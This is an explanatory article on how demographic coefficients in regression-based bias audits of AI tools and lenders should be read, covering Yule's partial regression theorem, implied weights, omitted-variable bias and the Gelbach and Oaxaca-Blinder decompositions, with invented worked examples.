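# What a demographic coefficient means in a regression-based bias audit, and how added covariates change the reported disparity

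## What does a regression-based bias audit measure?

A bias audit tests whether an automated system treats demographic groups differently. The system might be a language model that rates résumés, a lender's scoring software, or a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The auditor collects the system's outputs for many cases, such as scores, recommended salaries, or yes-or-no decisions, and compares them between groups. Auditors often make this comparison with a linear regression and report a single coefficient from it, which is easy to misread. For instance, they might report that applicants from one group score 4 points lower after controlling for education and experience.

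### Regression with a group variable

A linear regression is an equation that predicts one quantity from others. It multiplies each predictor by a fixed number, the coefficient, and adds up the results. Software picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, a method called least squares. If a regression of score on years of experience gives a coefficient of 4, the predicted score rises by 4 points with each extra year.

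Group membership is a category, so the auditor codes it as a number, 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Here are six invented applicants and their scores from an AI screening tool.

| Applicant | Group | Group variable | Years of experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | 56 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 4 | 54 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 6 | 62 |

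Suppose the auditor ignores experience for now and fits

predicted score = a + b × group.

The group variable takes only two values, so this equation gives only two predictions, a for everyone in group A and a + b for everyone in group B. Least squares chooses the prediction for each group that minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is the group's average score. Group A's average is 64, and the squared errors around it sum to 128. Predicting 65 instead would raise the sum to 131. So a is 64, the prediction for group B is its average of 54, and b is the difference between the two averages, 54 − 64 = −10.

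The demographic coefficient is b, the coefficient on the group variable. If the equation has no other variables, b equals the raw gap, which is the difference in average output between the two groups. With this coding, b is always group B minus group A, so a negative number means that group B gets lower outputs. Swapping the codes would only flip the sign. An audit of several groups uses one 0-or-1 variable for each group except a reference group, and the auditor compares all the others to that group.

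The arithmetic is the same when the output is a yes or no, written as 1 or 0, because the average of such a column is the share of people who got a yes. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe two hypothetical firms that each hire 30% of their male applicants and 20% of their female ones. With men as group A, the coefficient is −0.10 at both firms. But the first firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the second had 10. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the sign of its coefficient would have reversed. Auditors therefore print a margin of error next to the coefficient, but this margin only accounts for chance, not for the auditor's choice of other variables to include in the equation.

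That choice matters because few auditors stop at the raw gap. Applicants differ in ways that an employer may reasonably care about, and the usual remedy is to add covariates, meaning any variables in the regression other than the demographic one:

predicted score = a + b × group + c × years of experience.

The software now picks a, b and c together, and b is the adjusted gap. This gap is at best roughly the difference between members of the two groups who have the same experience, which is how people commonly describe it. A theorem that the British statistician G. Udny Yule proved in 1907 gives the exact description.

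### Real records and planted cues

One kind of audit, a records audit, uses outputs that a system gave to real people. In the best-known example, from 2016, the news organization ProPublica obtained the risk scores that a commercial algorithm called COMPAS had given to thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters ran a regression with race, age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending among the variables, and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The reporters needed covariates because the groups in such data differ in many ways besides race.

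In a cue experiment, the auditor writes the cases and changes only the cue, the part of the input that signals a group. The method is older than AI. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

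*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is a recent example of a regression-based audit of language models. The study used 12 files for each of three settings (résumés for hiring, credit files for lending, and emergency cases for medical triage) and put each file under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender, making 480 versions per setting. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked them in groups of four. The study then used regressions to estimate how outputs for Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names differed from those for the reference groups. In the rating task, every file appears under every name, so the groups have the same qualifications by construction.

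These designs measure different things. The textbook chapter treats most experiments with names as tests of "blindness", meaning whether the decision-maker directly uses the sensitive attribute. These experiments hold constant even simple stand-ins for race, such as an applicant's neighborhood, so they probably understate how much irrelevant characteristics reduce real applicants' chances of a callback. A records audit includes what happened to real applicants, along with any effect of their neighborhoods, but the auditor then has to work out which of the many differences between the groups produced the gap.

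Academic researchers and journalists run many of these audits, but companies and regulators also run them. Anthropic published a cue experiment on its own Claude 2 model in 2023, and US bank examiners have long run regressions on lenders' loan records. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the required figures are ratios of selection rates, calculated without covariates.

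### Mediators and confounders

Whether a covariate belongs in the regression depends on how it became associated with group membership. Suppose that past employers turned away applicants from group B, so that members of the group now have fewer years of work experience, and that the screening tool rewards experience. Experience is then a mediator, meaning a covariate on a causal path from group membership, or from a signal of it, to the tool's output. Part of the disadvantage of belonging to group B reaches the score through experience.

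A confounder is a covariate that affects both the demographic variable (or its signal) and the output, without being a result of either. Vohra and Ravikiran encountered one by accident when they reran part of the hiring task with reworded instructions to see whether phrasing mattered. Black names now seemed to do much worse, with a raw difference of −0.32, but this apparent penalty came from the mix of applications. In this smaller batch, the names were not spread evenly across the applications, and those under Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the comparison names. Using applications that the groups shared, the researchers estimated that the new wording had changed the racial gap by −0.01. The two figures measure slightly different things, since −0.32 is a gap and −0.01 is a change in a gap.

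In that batch, the experience listed in an application was part of the confounder. The application affected both which name was put on it and what rating it received, while the name had no effect on the work history. In data on real applicants, experience can be a mediator, or partly a confounder and partly a mediator. The column looks the same in each case and the regression treats it the same way, so the auditor has to know how the data were generated.

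### Two legal questions

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that group membership influenced a decision. Disparate impact means that, regardless of intent, a practice has an adverse effect on a group and the employer or lender cannot justify it. In Raghavan and Kim's account of a disparate-impact hiring case, the plaintiffs first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiffs can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the issue for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the Equal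 Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact call for different controls. An auditor looking for disparate treatment wants to compare applicants who are alike in everything the tool could properly consider, so the regression normally controls for experience. In a disparate-impact case, the weight the tool gives to experience may be what the parties dispute, and the employer has to justify it. An auditor who controls for experience from the start assumes that the weight is justified before the employer has shown that it is.

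Federal agencies are now retreating from disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from the federal credit rules as of July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. After the Justice Department concluded in a June opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Private and state-law claims survive because the opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Lawsuits over AI hiring tools also continue. The software company Workday must face claims in California that its product unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies,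 according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

### Same data, different disparities

Now give the six applicants in the table to two auditors. One regresses score on group alone and reports a disparity of −10 points. The other adds years of experience and gets

predicted score = 40 − 2 × group + 4 × years of experience,

which happens to fit all six scores exactly, as real data never would. This auditor reports a disparity of −2. Anyone can check that figure against the table: with four years of experience, the applicant from group A scored 56 and the one from group B scored 54, and with six years the scores were 64 and 62. The −10 is just as easy to check, since it is the difference between two averages.

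The company that sells the screening tool will prefer to publish the coefficient of −2, while a rejected applicant's lawyer will prefer the −10. Both can share their data and code, and anyone who reruns either regression will find no mistake.

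## What does the demographic coefficient compare once covariates are included?

With no covariates, the demographic coefficient is the difference between two group averages. Once the auditor adds years of experience, it is no longer obvious which applicants are being compared. Yule's 1907 partial regression theorem gives an exact answer.

The theorem breaks the calculation into two steps. The auditor first uses a linear regression to predict the group variable from the covariates, then subtracts the prediction from each person's actual value of 0 or 1. This is called partialling out the covariates, and the remainder is a residual. The auditor then regresses the output on only these residuals. The resulting coefficient is identical to the demographic coefficient in the full regression.

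The auditor already knows each applicant's group, but predicts it from experience to find the part of the group variable that experience does not account for. Only this part, the residual, contributes to the adjusted gap. If applicants from group B usually have less experience, a B applicant with many years of experience has a large residual, and a B applicant with few years has a small one.

### The theorem in symbols

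Write y for a person's output, g for the group variable and x for a covariate. The full regression splits each output into a prediction and an error e:

y = a + b g + c x + e.

The regression of group on the covariate splits the group variable in the same way, with r as the residual:

g = p + q x + r.

The theorem is then

b = Σ r y / Σ r²,

where Σ means a sum over everyone in the data. The demographic coefficient is the sum of residual times output, divided by the sum of squared residuals.

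The proof uses the fact that least-squares errors sum to zero, both on their own and after each is multiplied by that person's value of any predictor in the regression. Otherwise, shifting a coefficient slightly would reduce the sum of squared errors. So Σe, Σeg and Σex are zero, and for the second regression Σr and Σrx are zero.

Multiply the first equation by r and add up over everyone:

Σ r y = a Σ r + b Σ r g + c Σ r x + Σ r e.

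The terms in a and c vanish. The last term also vanishes, because r is g minus a constant and a multiple of x, and the sum of e times each of those is zero. In the remaining term, substituting p + qx + r for g shows that Σrg = Σr². That leaves Σry = bΣr², and dividing by Σr² gives the formula. Extra covariates add more terms like the one in c, which vanish for the same reason.

The division is undefined only when the covariates predict group membership perfectly. Every residual is then zero, and the regression has no demographic coefficient to report.

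### Eight applicants

Here is a new set of invented applicants, with numbers that make the fractions come out evenly. A regression of the group variable on experience gives

predicted group = 4/3 − (years of experience) / 6,

so the prediction falls from 1 for someone with two years to 0 for someone with eight.

| Applicant | Group variable | Years | Score | Predicted group | Residual | Residual × score |
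|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 4 | 58 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −38.67 |
| A2 | 0 | 6 | 62 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −20.67 |
| A3 | 0 | 6 | 62 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −20.67 |
| A4 | 0 | 8 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 52 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 4 | 56 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 18.67 |
| B3 | 1 | 4 | 56 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 18.67 |
| B4 | 1 | 6 | 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 40.00 |

Group A averages 62 points and group B averages 56, so the raw gap is −6. For the adjusted gap, the last column sums to −2.67 (exactly −8/3) and the squared residuals sum to 4/3. Dividing one by the other gives −2. The full regression agrees:

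predicted score = 50 − 2 × group + 2 × years of experience.

The other 4 points of the raw gap go with group A's two extra years of average experience.

### Partialling out the wrong variable

Yule's version of the theorem partials the covariates out of both the group variable and the output, which gives the same coefficient. The group variable's residuals r sum to zero when multiplied by any covariate, so the part of the output y that the covariates predict adds nothing to Σry. Ding (2024) stresses in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* that residualizing the variable of interest is crucial but residualizing the output is not.

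An auditor who adjusts only the output for experience gets a different answer. Suppose the auditor regresses score on experience, subtracts the predictions to get "experience-adjusted scores", and compares the two groups' averages. For the eight applicants, the adjusted scores average +0.67 in group A and −0.67 in group B, a gap of −1.33 instead of −2.

Adjusting scores with a regression on experience alone removes part of the disparity along with the effect of experience. Applicants with more experience are also more likely to belong to group A, so the experience coefficient in that regression includes part of the group difference. It is 2.33 points per year, compared with 2 in the full regression. This shortcut can only shrink the group coefficient toward zero, and the proportion lost equals the share of the variation in the group variable that the covariates predict, which is one third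 here. Auditors who report a gap in "adjusted scores" should therefore explain how they adjusted them.

### How much each applicant counts

In this formula, each applicant's weight is their residual divided by 4/3, the sum of the squared residuals, with the minus sign dropped in group A. The weights add up to 1 within each group, and the demographic coefficient is group B's weighted average score minus group A's.

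| Applicant | Years | Score | Weight in the raw gap | Weight in the adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 58 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 6 | 62 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 6 | 62 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A4 | 8 | 66 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B1 | 2 | 52 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B2 | 4 | 56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B3 | 4 | 56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B4 | 6 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With these weights, group A averages 60 points and group B averages 58, which gives the −2 again. By counting some people more than others, the regression has also brought average experience to five years in both groups, from six in group A and four in group B.

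Two applicants, A4 and B1, have no effect on the adjusted gap. If the screening tool had given A4 a score of 96 instead of 66, the raw gap would have gone from −6 to −13.5, but the adjusted gap would still be −2. A4 has eight years of experience and B1 has two, and they drop out because the line that predicts group membership from experience happens to pass through exactly 0 (group A) at eight years and exactly 1 (group B) at two. An auditor may be content with leaving them out, since neither has a counterpart with the same experience in the other group, but the calculation does not depend on whether such counterparts exist.

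If A4 had twelve years of experience, the prediction for group membership would fall below 0, and A4's weight in group A's average would be −1/11. Because that weight is negative, giving A4 11 extra points would lower group A's weighted average by one point and shrink group B's measured disadvantage by the same amount. The tool would therefore look fairer after raising the score of someone in the favored group.

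Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, derived an exact formula for the regression's weights with any number of covariates. They proved that the weights always equalize the groups' averages of the covariates in the regression, and that some weights can be negative. Among all weights that add up to 1 and bring both groups to the same covariate averages as the regression does, the regression's weights vary the least. If the groups already have the same covariate averages, everyone in a group gets the same weight and the adjusted gap equals the raw gap.

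The weights depend only on group membership and the covariates, not the tool's outputs. An auditor with a list of applicants could therefore compute and publish the weights before the tool had scored anyone. Readers could then see how much the result would depend on a few people, and they would know that the auditor hadn't chosen the covariates after seeing which ones gave a convenient answer.

In *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression*, Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2023) suggest reporting several figures alongside the coefficient. One is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the sum of the squared weights. Each group of four applicants has an effective sample size of about 2.7. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, which the number of applicants alone doesn't show.

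### A population nobody chose

In the example, the weighted groups each average five years of experience, which is also the average for all eight applicants. The weighted average matches the overall average because the groups are the same size and have the same spread of experience. In most data, the weighted groups still share the same average, but it differs from the overall average.

Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta illustrate this with simulated data on 100 people who joined a health insurance plan and 200 who did not. Average income was $27,200 among those who joined and $44,400 among the rest. A regression that controlled for income and hospital visits weighted the two groups so that each had an average income of $28,500. This figure matches neither group's original average, and the analyst did not choose it. They warn that a profile like this may describe a population that does not exist.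 This does not matter if the gap is the same for everyone, but if the gap varies with income, the regression estimates it for a different population from the one the analyst meant to study.

Groups with equal covariate averages can still have different distributions. For example, two groups can both average five years of experience even if everyone in one has five years and the other is half novices and half veterans. The regression equalizes the average of a squared covariate, or of a product of two covariates, only if the auditor adds that term to the model.

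There is one way to set up the regression so that it does compare people with identical covariate values. Instead of a single variable for years of experience, the auditor can enter a separate 0-or-1 variable for each value: one for applicants with four years, another for those with six, and so on. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, used the partial regression theorem to show that the coefficient is then a weighted average of the gaps within each value. Each gap's weight is proportional to

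(share of all people with that value) × (fraction in group B) × (fraction in group A).

The product of the two fractions is largest where the groups are evenly mixed and zero where only one group appears. Among the eight applicants, the gap is −2 at both four and six years, and the two gaps get equal weight. The applicants with two and eight years drop out, this time because they have no counterparts in the other group. The drawback is that real audits have many covariates, and the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of people.

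### Where "kept constant" came from

Auditors usually describe the adjusted gap as the effect of group membership "holding experience constant". Corielli (2025), in *George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas*, traces this phrase, which predates the theorem, to Yule's work on poverty in Victorian England.

Least squares began in astronomy and land surveying, where physics or geometry gave the coefficients their meaning, such as the elements of a comet's orbit. Yule and his contemporaries had no such theory when they applied regression to heredity and social policy, so the meaning had to come from the method itself. The same is true for an auditor who regresses a tool's scores on race and experience without an account of how the tool works.

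In an 1899 paper, Yule asked whether giving poor people relief outside the workhouse, known as out-relief, increased pauperism. He compared changes in pauperism with changes in the proportion of out-relief. An equation with only those two quantities was open to what he called a "double interpretation", because out-relief might act directly on pauperism, or both might follow from wider economic and social changes. So he added variables such as the change in the age distribution, and wrote that the coefficient on out-relief now gave its contribution "when all the others are kept constant".

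Yule had kept nothing constant, since his records came from different districts where everything changed at once. By Corielli's account, he knew that the wording was loose and took eight years to replace it. He had already seen that the phrase was accurate when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, because the relation between two of them is then the same at every value of the third. Selecting only the cases with one value of the third variable would give the same coefficient. In other data, the coefficient has only what he called an "average significance", and he could not yet say what it was a coefficient of.

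By Yule's 1907 theorem, a coefficient in a multiple regression equals the coefficient from a simple regression between two sets of residuals, whatever the shape of the data. Both sets can be calculated, one by regressing the outcome on the other covariates and one by regressing the variable of interest on them. Yule then used the theorem to reanalyze the pauperism data.

The old wording stayed in use, partly through Yule. The second edition of *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* (Yule, 1912) again describes the other variables as "kept constant" or corrected for, but adds "so far as this may be done with a linear equation". In the book's reworked figures for 32 London poor-law districts, each additional point of change in the out-relief ratio goes with 0.325 of a point of change in pauperism, after allowing for changes in population and in the proportion of old people. The book's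 correlation and standard deviations imply a coefficient of about 0.36 without those two covariates.

Corielli is a little generous in crediting Yule's textbook with relying on the theorem alone after that opening description. In an example with 38 rural districts, Yule, who invented the theorem, returns to describing a comparison. He interprets a coefficient as a statement about earnings "in unions with a given percentage of the population in receipt of relief". Probably few of the 38 had the same percentage, so the data could hardly supply that comparison.

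In a later edition of his textbook, Yule advises readers to treat a partial correlation as, in general, a kind of average, because the correlation usually differs between bands of the controlled variable. He suggests checking this by sorting the data into those bands and recalculating the correlation within each. An auditor with enough data can do the same by computing the gap separately for applicants with little, moderate and long experience.

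Yule's textbook went through 14 editions by 1958, and its results became so familiar that people stopped citing him. The theorem is now usually named after other people. Frisch and Waugh (1933), in *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends*, addressed a dispute among economists over how to analyze data that drift over time, such as sugar prices and consumption. Some economists removed the trend from each series before running a regression. Others left the trends in and added time as another variable, believing that this gave a truer result. Frisch and Waugh proved that the two methods always give the same coefficient, and showed this in an example with seven observations, where both methods gave 0.484. They did not cite Yule, although Frisch had mentioned Yule's formulas by name in a paper two years earlier.

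Economists later added the name of Michael Lovell, who wrote about the result in 1963, calling it the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Basu (2023), in *The Yule-Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem*, proposes putting Yule's name first.

Yule returned to the subject in 1936 to object to how people had come to understand "kept constant." They had begun to read regression coefficients as partial derivatives. A partial derivative is the rate at which a quantity changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. The coefficient b is a partial derivative of the fitted equation, since raising g by one and leaving x alone changes the prediction by b. But the applicants in the data did not change groups while their experience stayed the same, and the regression contains no information about what would have happened if they had.

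### What the algebra leaves open

Ding emphasizes that the theorem is a fact of linear algebra and needs no probabilistic assumption about where the data came from. It holds for a hand-picked sample as well as a random one. It would also hold if the auditor replaced experience with the last digit of each applicant's phone number. The coefficient would then be the gap after partialling out that digit, which would be mathematically correct but useless for the audit.

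The usual reading of an adjusted gap, that the tool scores group B applicants 2 points lower than *similar* applicants from group A, requires two conditions that the theorem doesn't guarantee. The covariates must capture what makes two applicants similar for the purpose at hand. The auditor also needs some reason to trust a linear fit where the groups' experience differs, because the reading can fail if the relation between experience and score is curved or the gap varies with experience. The software reports the coefficient whether or not these conditions hold.

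In a textbook, Ding writes, "We cannot hold X1 constant using pure linear algebra," where X1 stands for the covariates. Researchers can sometimes hold a variable constant when they collect the data, by running an experiment in which they set its value. An audit of existing records has no equivalent step.

The like-for-like reading happens to be right for the eight applicants, because applicants from the two groups with the same experience score 2 points apart. But an audit that controls for education, experience, job title, location and a dozen skills may contain no two applicants from different groups who match on all of them. The regression will still produce a coefficient, which is the difference between two weighted averages, with weights that give both groups the same average on every covariate. The auditor will still be tempted to describe it as a comparison of people with the same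 qualifications, which is less accurate.

In 1933, economists were arguing about which regression revealed the "true" relationship between two variables. Frisch and Waugh replied that "true" has no meaning until someone specifies the theory the estimate is supposed to match. Similarly, an auditor who calls an adjusted gap the true disparity has to say how a fair tool would use experience before anyone can judge whether controlling for it was right.

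### What carries over to the margin of error

Auditors calculate the margin of error from the coefficient's standard error, an estimate of how much the coefficient would vary by chance. Ding examined how far the theorem extends to standard errors. If the auditor partials the covariates out of both the group variable and the output, the ordinary standard error matches the one from the full regression, apart from a small correction for the number of covariates. In a dataset on 74 cars that is often used for practice, with price as the output, the coefficient on weight has a standard error of 0.850 in the full regression and 0.844 when the covariates are partialed out first.

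The original robust standard error, which allows the size of the errors to differ from case to case, and the basic cluster-robust version both match exactly. Auditors need the cluster-robust version when cases come in related groups, such as one résumé sent out under 40 names. Several newer robust versions do not match, because they also depend on how unusual each case's covariates are.

Partialling out only the group variable gives the right coefficient but the wrong standard error. The full regression predicts all eight applicants' scores perfectly, so its errors are zero. Regressing the raw scores on the group residuals gives the same coefficient of −2 but misses A4's score by 7 points, because the variation in scores that experience explained is now part of the error. An auditor who calculates the coefficient in two steps should take the standard error from the full regression.

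## Why does the coefficient change when a covariate is added?

Adding experience to the regression changed the gap for the eight applicants from −6 to −2. An identity explains this 4-point change by comparing two regressions on the same data: a short one with only the group variable, and a long one that also includes the covariate.

### The short and long regressions

Write the long regression as before:

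y = a + b g + c x + e.

The errors sum to zero, as do their products with g, so they also sum to zero within each group. Averaging the equation group by group then gives

average output in B = a + b + c × (average x in B)

average output in A = a + c × (average x in A).

Subtract the second line from the first. The constant a drops out, and the left side becomes the raw gap, which is the short regression's coefficient:

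short coefficient = long coefficient + (covariate's slope) × (group gap in the covariate).

Among the eight applicants, each year of experience adds 2 points and group B averages two fewer years, so the group B coefficient without experience in the model is −2 + 2 × (−2) = −6. For the six applicants in the first table, the same calculation gives −2 + 4 × (−2) = −10.

The slope has to come from the long regression, because a slope estimated without the group variable would give the same wrong answer, −1.33, as the "experience-adjusted scores" did.

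If the short regression already contains some covariates, the identity still holds, but the group gap in the new covariate becomes an adjusted gap, which is the demographic coefficient from regressing the new covariate on group and the old covariates. This general version is purely algebraic, like Yule's theorem. Statisticians call it Cochran's formula, although Ding notes that Cochran credited it to Fisher.

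*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula to nonlinear models. The estimate changes by the average product of two quantities: how much the new covariate changes each person's predicted output, and how much it changes the weight on that person. In the eight-applicant example, adding experience lowers A1's predicted score by 4 points, from the group average of 62 to 58, and raises A1's weight from 0.25 to 0.5. A4's prediction rises by 4 points, while A4's weight falls from 0.25 to 0. Together, these changes lower group A's weighted average by 2 points. The changes for B1 and B4 raise group B's average by 2 points in the same way, so the gap changes by 4 points.

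### When the coefficient shrinks, stays, grows or changes sign

Suppose the raw gap is fixed at −6 points and each year of experience adds a fixed 2 points. The adjusted gap then depends only on the difference in average experience between the groups.

| Group gap in experience (years) | Slope × gap | Adjusted gap | Compared with −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | Unchanged |
| −2 | −4 | −2 | Smaller |
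| −3 | −6 | 0 | Gone |
| −4 | −8 | +2 | Opposite sign |
| +1 | +2 | −8 | Larger |

In the last row, group B has more experience and still scores lower, so controlling for experience makes the disparity bigger.

Most of these cases occur in real data. PyFixest's *How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for a Python regression package, uses 4,165 records of US workers' wages from 1976 to 1982. With women as group A and men as group B, the raw gap is 0.474 in the logarithm of wages, so men typically earned about 61% more. Adding years of education leaves the gap at 0.474 because the men and women had almost the same amount of education, even though each year is associated with roughly 6.5% higher pay. Adding experience next lowers the gap to 0.425. Adding occupation then raises it to 0.444, because white-collar jobs paid more and the women held them more often.

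If the demographic coefficient barely changes when a covariate is added, that is only weak evidence that the covariate doesn't affect the output. The groups may just have similar levels of the covariate.

### A bias corrected or a disparity moved

Econometricians call the product of slope and group gap the omitted-variable bias, which implies that the long coefficient is correct and the short one is wrong because its regression omits the covariate. Researchers who study mediators call the same product the indirect effect, which implies that the short coefficient is a real total effect and that part of it runs through the covariate. The two standard ways to estimate an indirect effect are to subtract the long coefficient from the short one and to multiply the two slopes along the path. The identity above proves that these methods always agree, a result Ding sets as a homework problem.

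The −4 for the eight applicants has two possible meanings. If an auditor made up the applications and happened to put group A names on the more experienced ones, experience is a confounder, the −4 is an error, and the long regression removes it. If past employers turned away real applicants from group B, experience is a mediator, and the −4 is a loss those applicants suffer when the tool scores them. In that case, the long regression only attributes the loss to experience instead of group. The auditor cannot determine which case applies from any statistic calculated from the eight rows.

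*DEPART* (2026), an audit of how well language models work in different languages, shows how easily readers could confuse explaining a disparity with reducing it. It measures a spread between languages rather than a demographic coefficient, but the same logic applies. On tests of language understanding, accuracy typically varied by about 8 percentage points from language to language. Adding features of the languages, such as their script and family, to the statistical model lowered the unexplained spread to 3.5 points and accounted for 79% of the variance between languages. People who use the badly served languages still get less accurate answers, but the features suggest a likely reason.

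Even when every covariate is a confounder, adding one can make the estimate worse. *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment* (2016) analyzes confounders that push in opposite directions. Suppose the true gap is −1, one confounder contributes −3 to the raw gap, another contributes +3, and the two are unrelated within groups. The two contributions happen to cancel, so the raw gap is also −1. An auditor who has data on only the first confounder and controls for it will report +2.

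### The order of entry

Audits with several covariates often add them one at a time and credit each with the change it produces in the coefficient, but that change depends on the order in which they are added.

Imagine a tool that rewards both years of experience and professional certificates. Group B averages one year less and one certificate less. In the full regression, a year is worth 2 points, a certificate is worth 3, and the demographic coefficient is −1. The raw gap is therefore

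−1 + 2 × (−1) + 3 × (−1) = −6.

The two covariates are also correlated. Within each group, an extra year of experience is associated with an extra third of a certificate, and an extra certificate is associated with an extra half-year of experience.

If experience is the only covariate added, its slope includes some of the value of certificates, because more experienced people tend to have more certificates. The slope is 2 + 3 × 1/3 = 3 points, and the gap shrinks from −6 to −3. If certificates are the only covariate added, their slope is 3 + 2 × 1/2 = 4 points, and the gap shrinks from −6 to −2. In both cases, adding the other covariate shrinks the gap to −1.

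| Method | Credited to experience | Credited to certificates | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience first | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Certificates first | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Full-model slopes | −2 | −3 | −1 |

A company that wanted to say the disparity was mostly about experience could enter experience first, or it could enter certificates first and attribute four fifths of the explained part to them.

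Studies still commonly add covariates in blocks and report how the gap changes at each step. *Global training and the collaborative structure of elite U.S. science* (2026) does this for the gap between researchers with foreign and domestic degrees in how often they produce papers in the top 1% by citations. Adding some blocks can widen the gap, which the paper attributes to overlapping or suppressing relationships among the covariates.

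### Gelbach's decomposition

The last row of the table is the solution Gelbach (2016) proposed in *When Do Covariates Matter?* It multiplies each covariate's slope in the full regression by the raw group gap in that covariate. The resulting contributions add up to the whole difference between the short and long coefficients, and there is no order to choose because all the covariates enter together. Gelbach also derived margins of error for each contribution.

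In the wage data, adding ethnicity lowers the gap between men and women by 0.038 if it is added first and by 0.022 if it is added last. Gelbach's method gives a reduction of 0.023 for ethnicity. The full split of the 0.064 difference is as follows.

| Covariate | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Experience | 0.039 |
| Ethnicity | 0.023 |
| Industry | 0.018 |
| Education | 0.001 |
| Calendar year | 0.000 |
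| Occupation | −0.016 |

Calendar year contributes exactly zero to the change in the coefficient because the share of men in the data is the same every year. Yet adding it to the regression one step before ethnicity moves the coefficient from 0.428 to 0.432. Wages rose over the period, so including the year changes the slopes of the other covariates, whose values differ between men and women. The step-by-step method attributes the resulting change in the coefficient to calendar year.

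The PyFixest tutorial calls the short coefficient the "direct effect" and the long one the "full effect", but in research on mediators the long coefficient is the candidate for the direct effect.

The results of Gelbach's method don't depend on the order in which covariates are added, but they still depend on which covariates are in the full regression. If the auditor had no data on certificates, the method would again attribute −3 to experience.

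### When the groups have different slopes

An older method, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, allows a covariate's coefficient to differ between groups. It is named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. The analyst fits a separate regression in each group and splits the raw gap into a part explained by differences in covariate averages and an unexplained part. Kitagawa's own version sorts people into cells by their covariate values instead of fitting regressions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that the two versions nearly agree if the regression has an indicator for every cell.

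The eight applicants have the same slope in both groups, 2 points per year, so this method gives −4 explained and −2 unexplained, just like Gelbach's. Now keep everyone's experience and both average scores but let a year be worth 3 points in group A and 1 point in group B:

group A: score = 44 + 3 × years

group B: score = 52 + 1 × years.

Group B still averages two years less. At group A's rate of 3 points per year, that difference explains −6 points, which is the whole gap. At group B's rate of 1 point per year, it explains −2 and leaves −4 unexplained. The analyst has to pick one group's rate as the reference, and in this example that choice determines whether any disparity remains unexplained.

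Each answer is correct at a different level of experience. At four years, group B's average, the two lines meet at 56 points, so the gap is 0. At six years, group A's average, the gap is −4. A single regression with one common slope gives −2, which is the gap at five years. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) gives an example in which the two explained parts can be arbitrarily far apart while the total gap stays fixed at 1.

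Gelbach shows that his decomposition includes the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition as a special case. For an auditor, the practical difference is whether the regression forces a year of experience to count equally for both groups. If the tool gives experience less weight in group B, that is itself a form of disparity, and a regression with one slope for both groups hides it by averaging the two weights.

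Both methods assume linear relationships. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) tested two popular ways of decomposing a nonlinear relationship and found that they could show a difference in how two populations' covariates relate to outcomes when there was none.

### Direct and indirect effects

Auditors need more than the identity to call the long coefficient the direct effect of group membership and the rest the indirect effect through experience, because these are causal claims. Martin Huber's *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (2015) argues that the usual decompositions of wage gaps amount to assuming a mediation model that is probably too simple. These decompositions control for variables determined after birth, which gender or ethnicity may have influenced.

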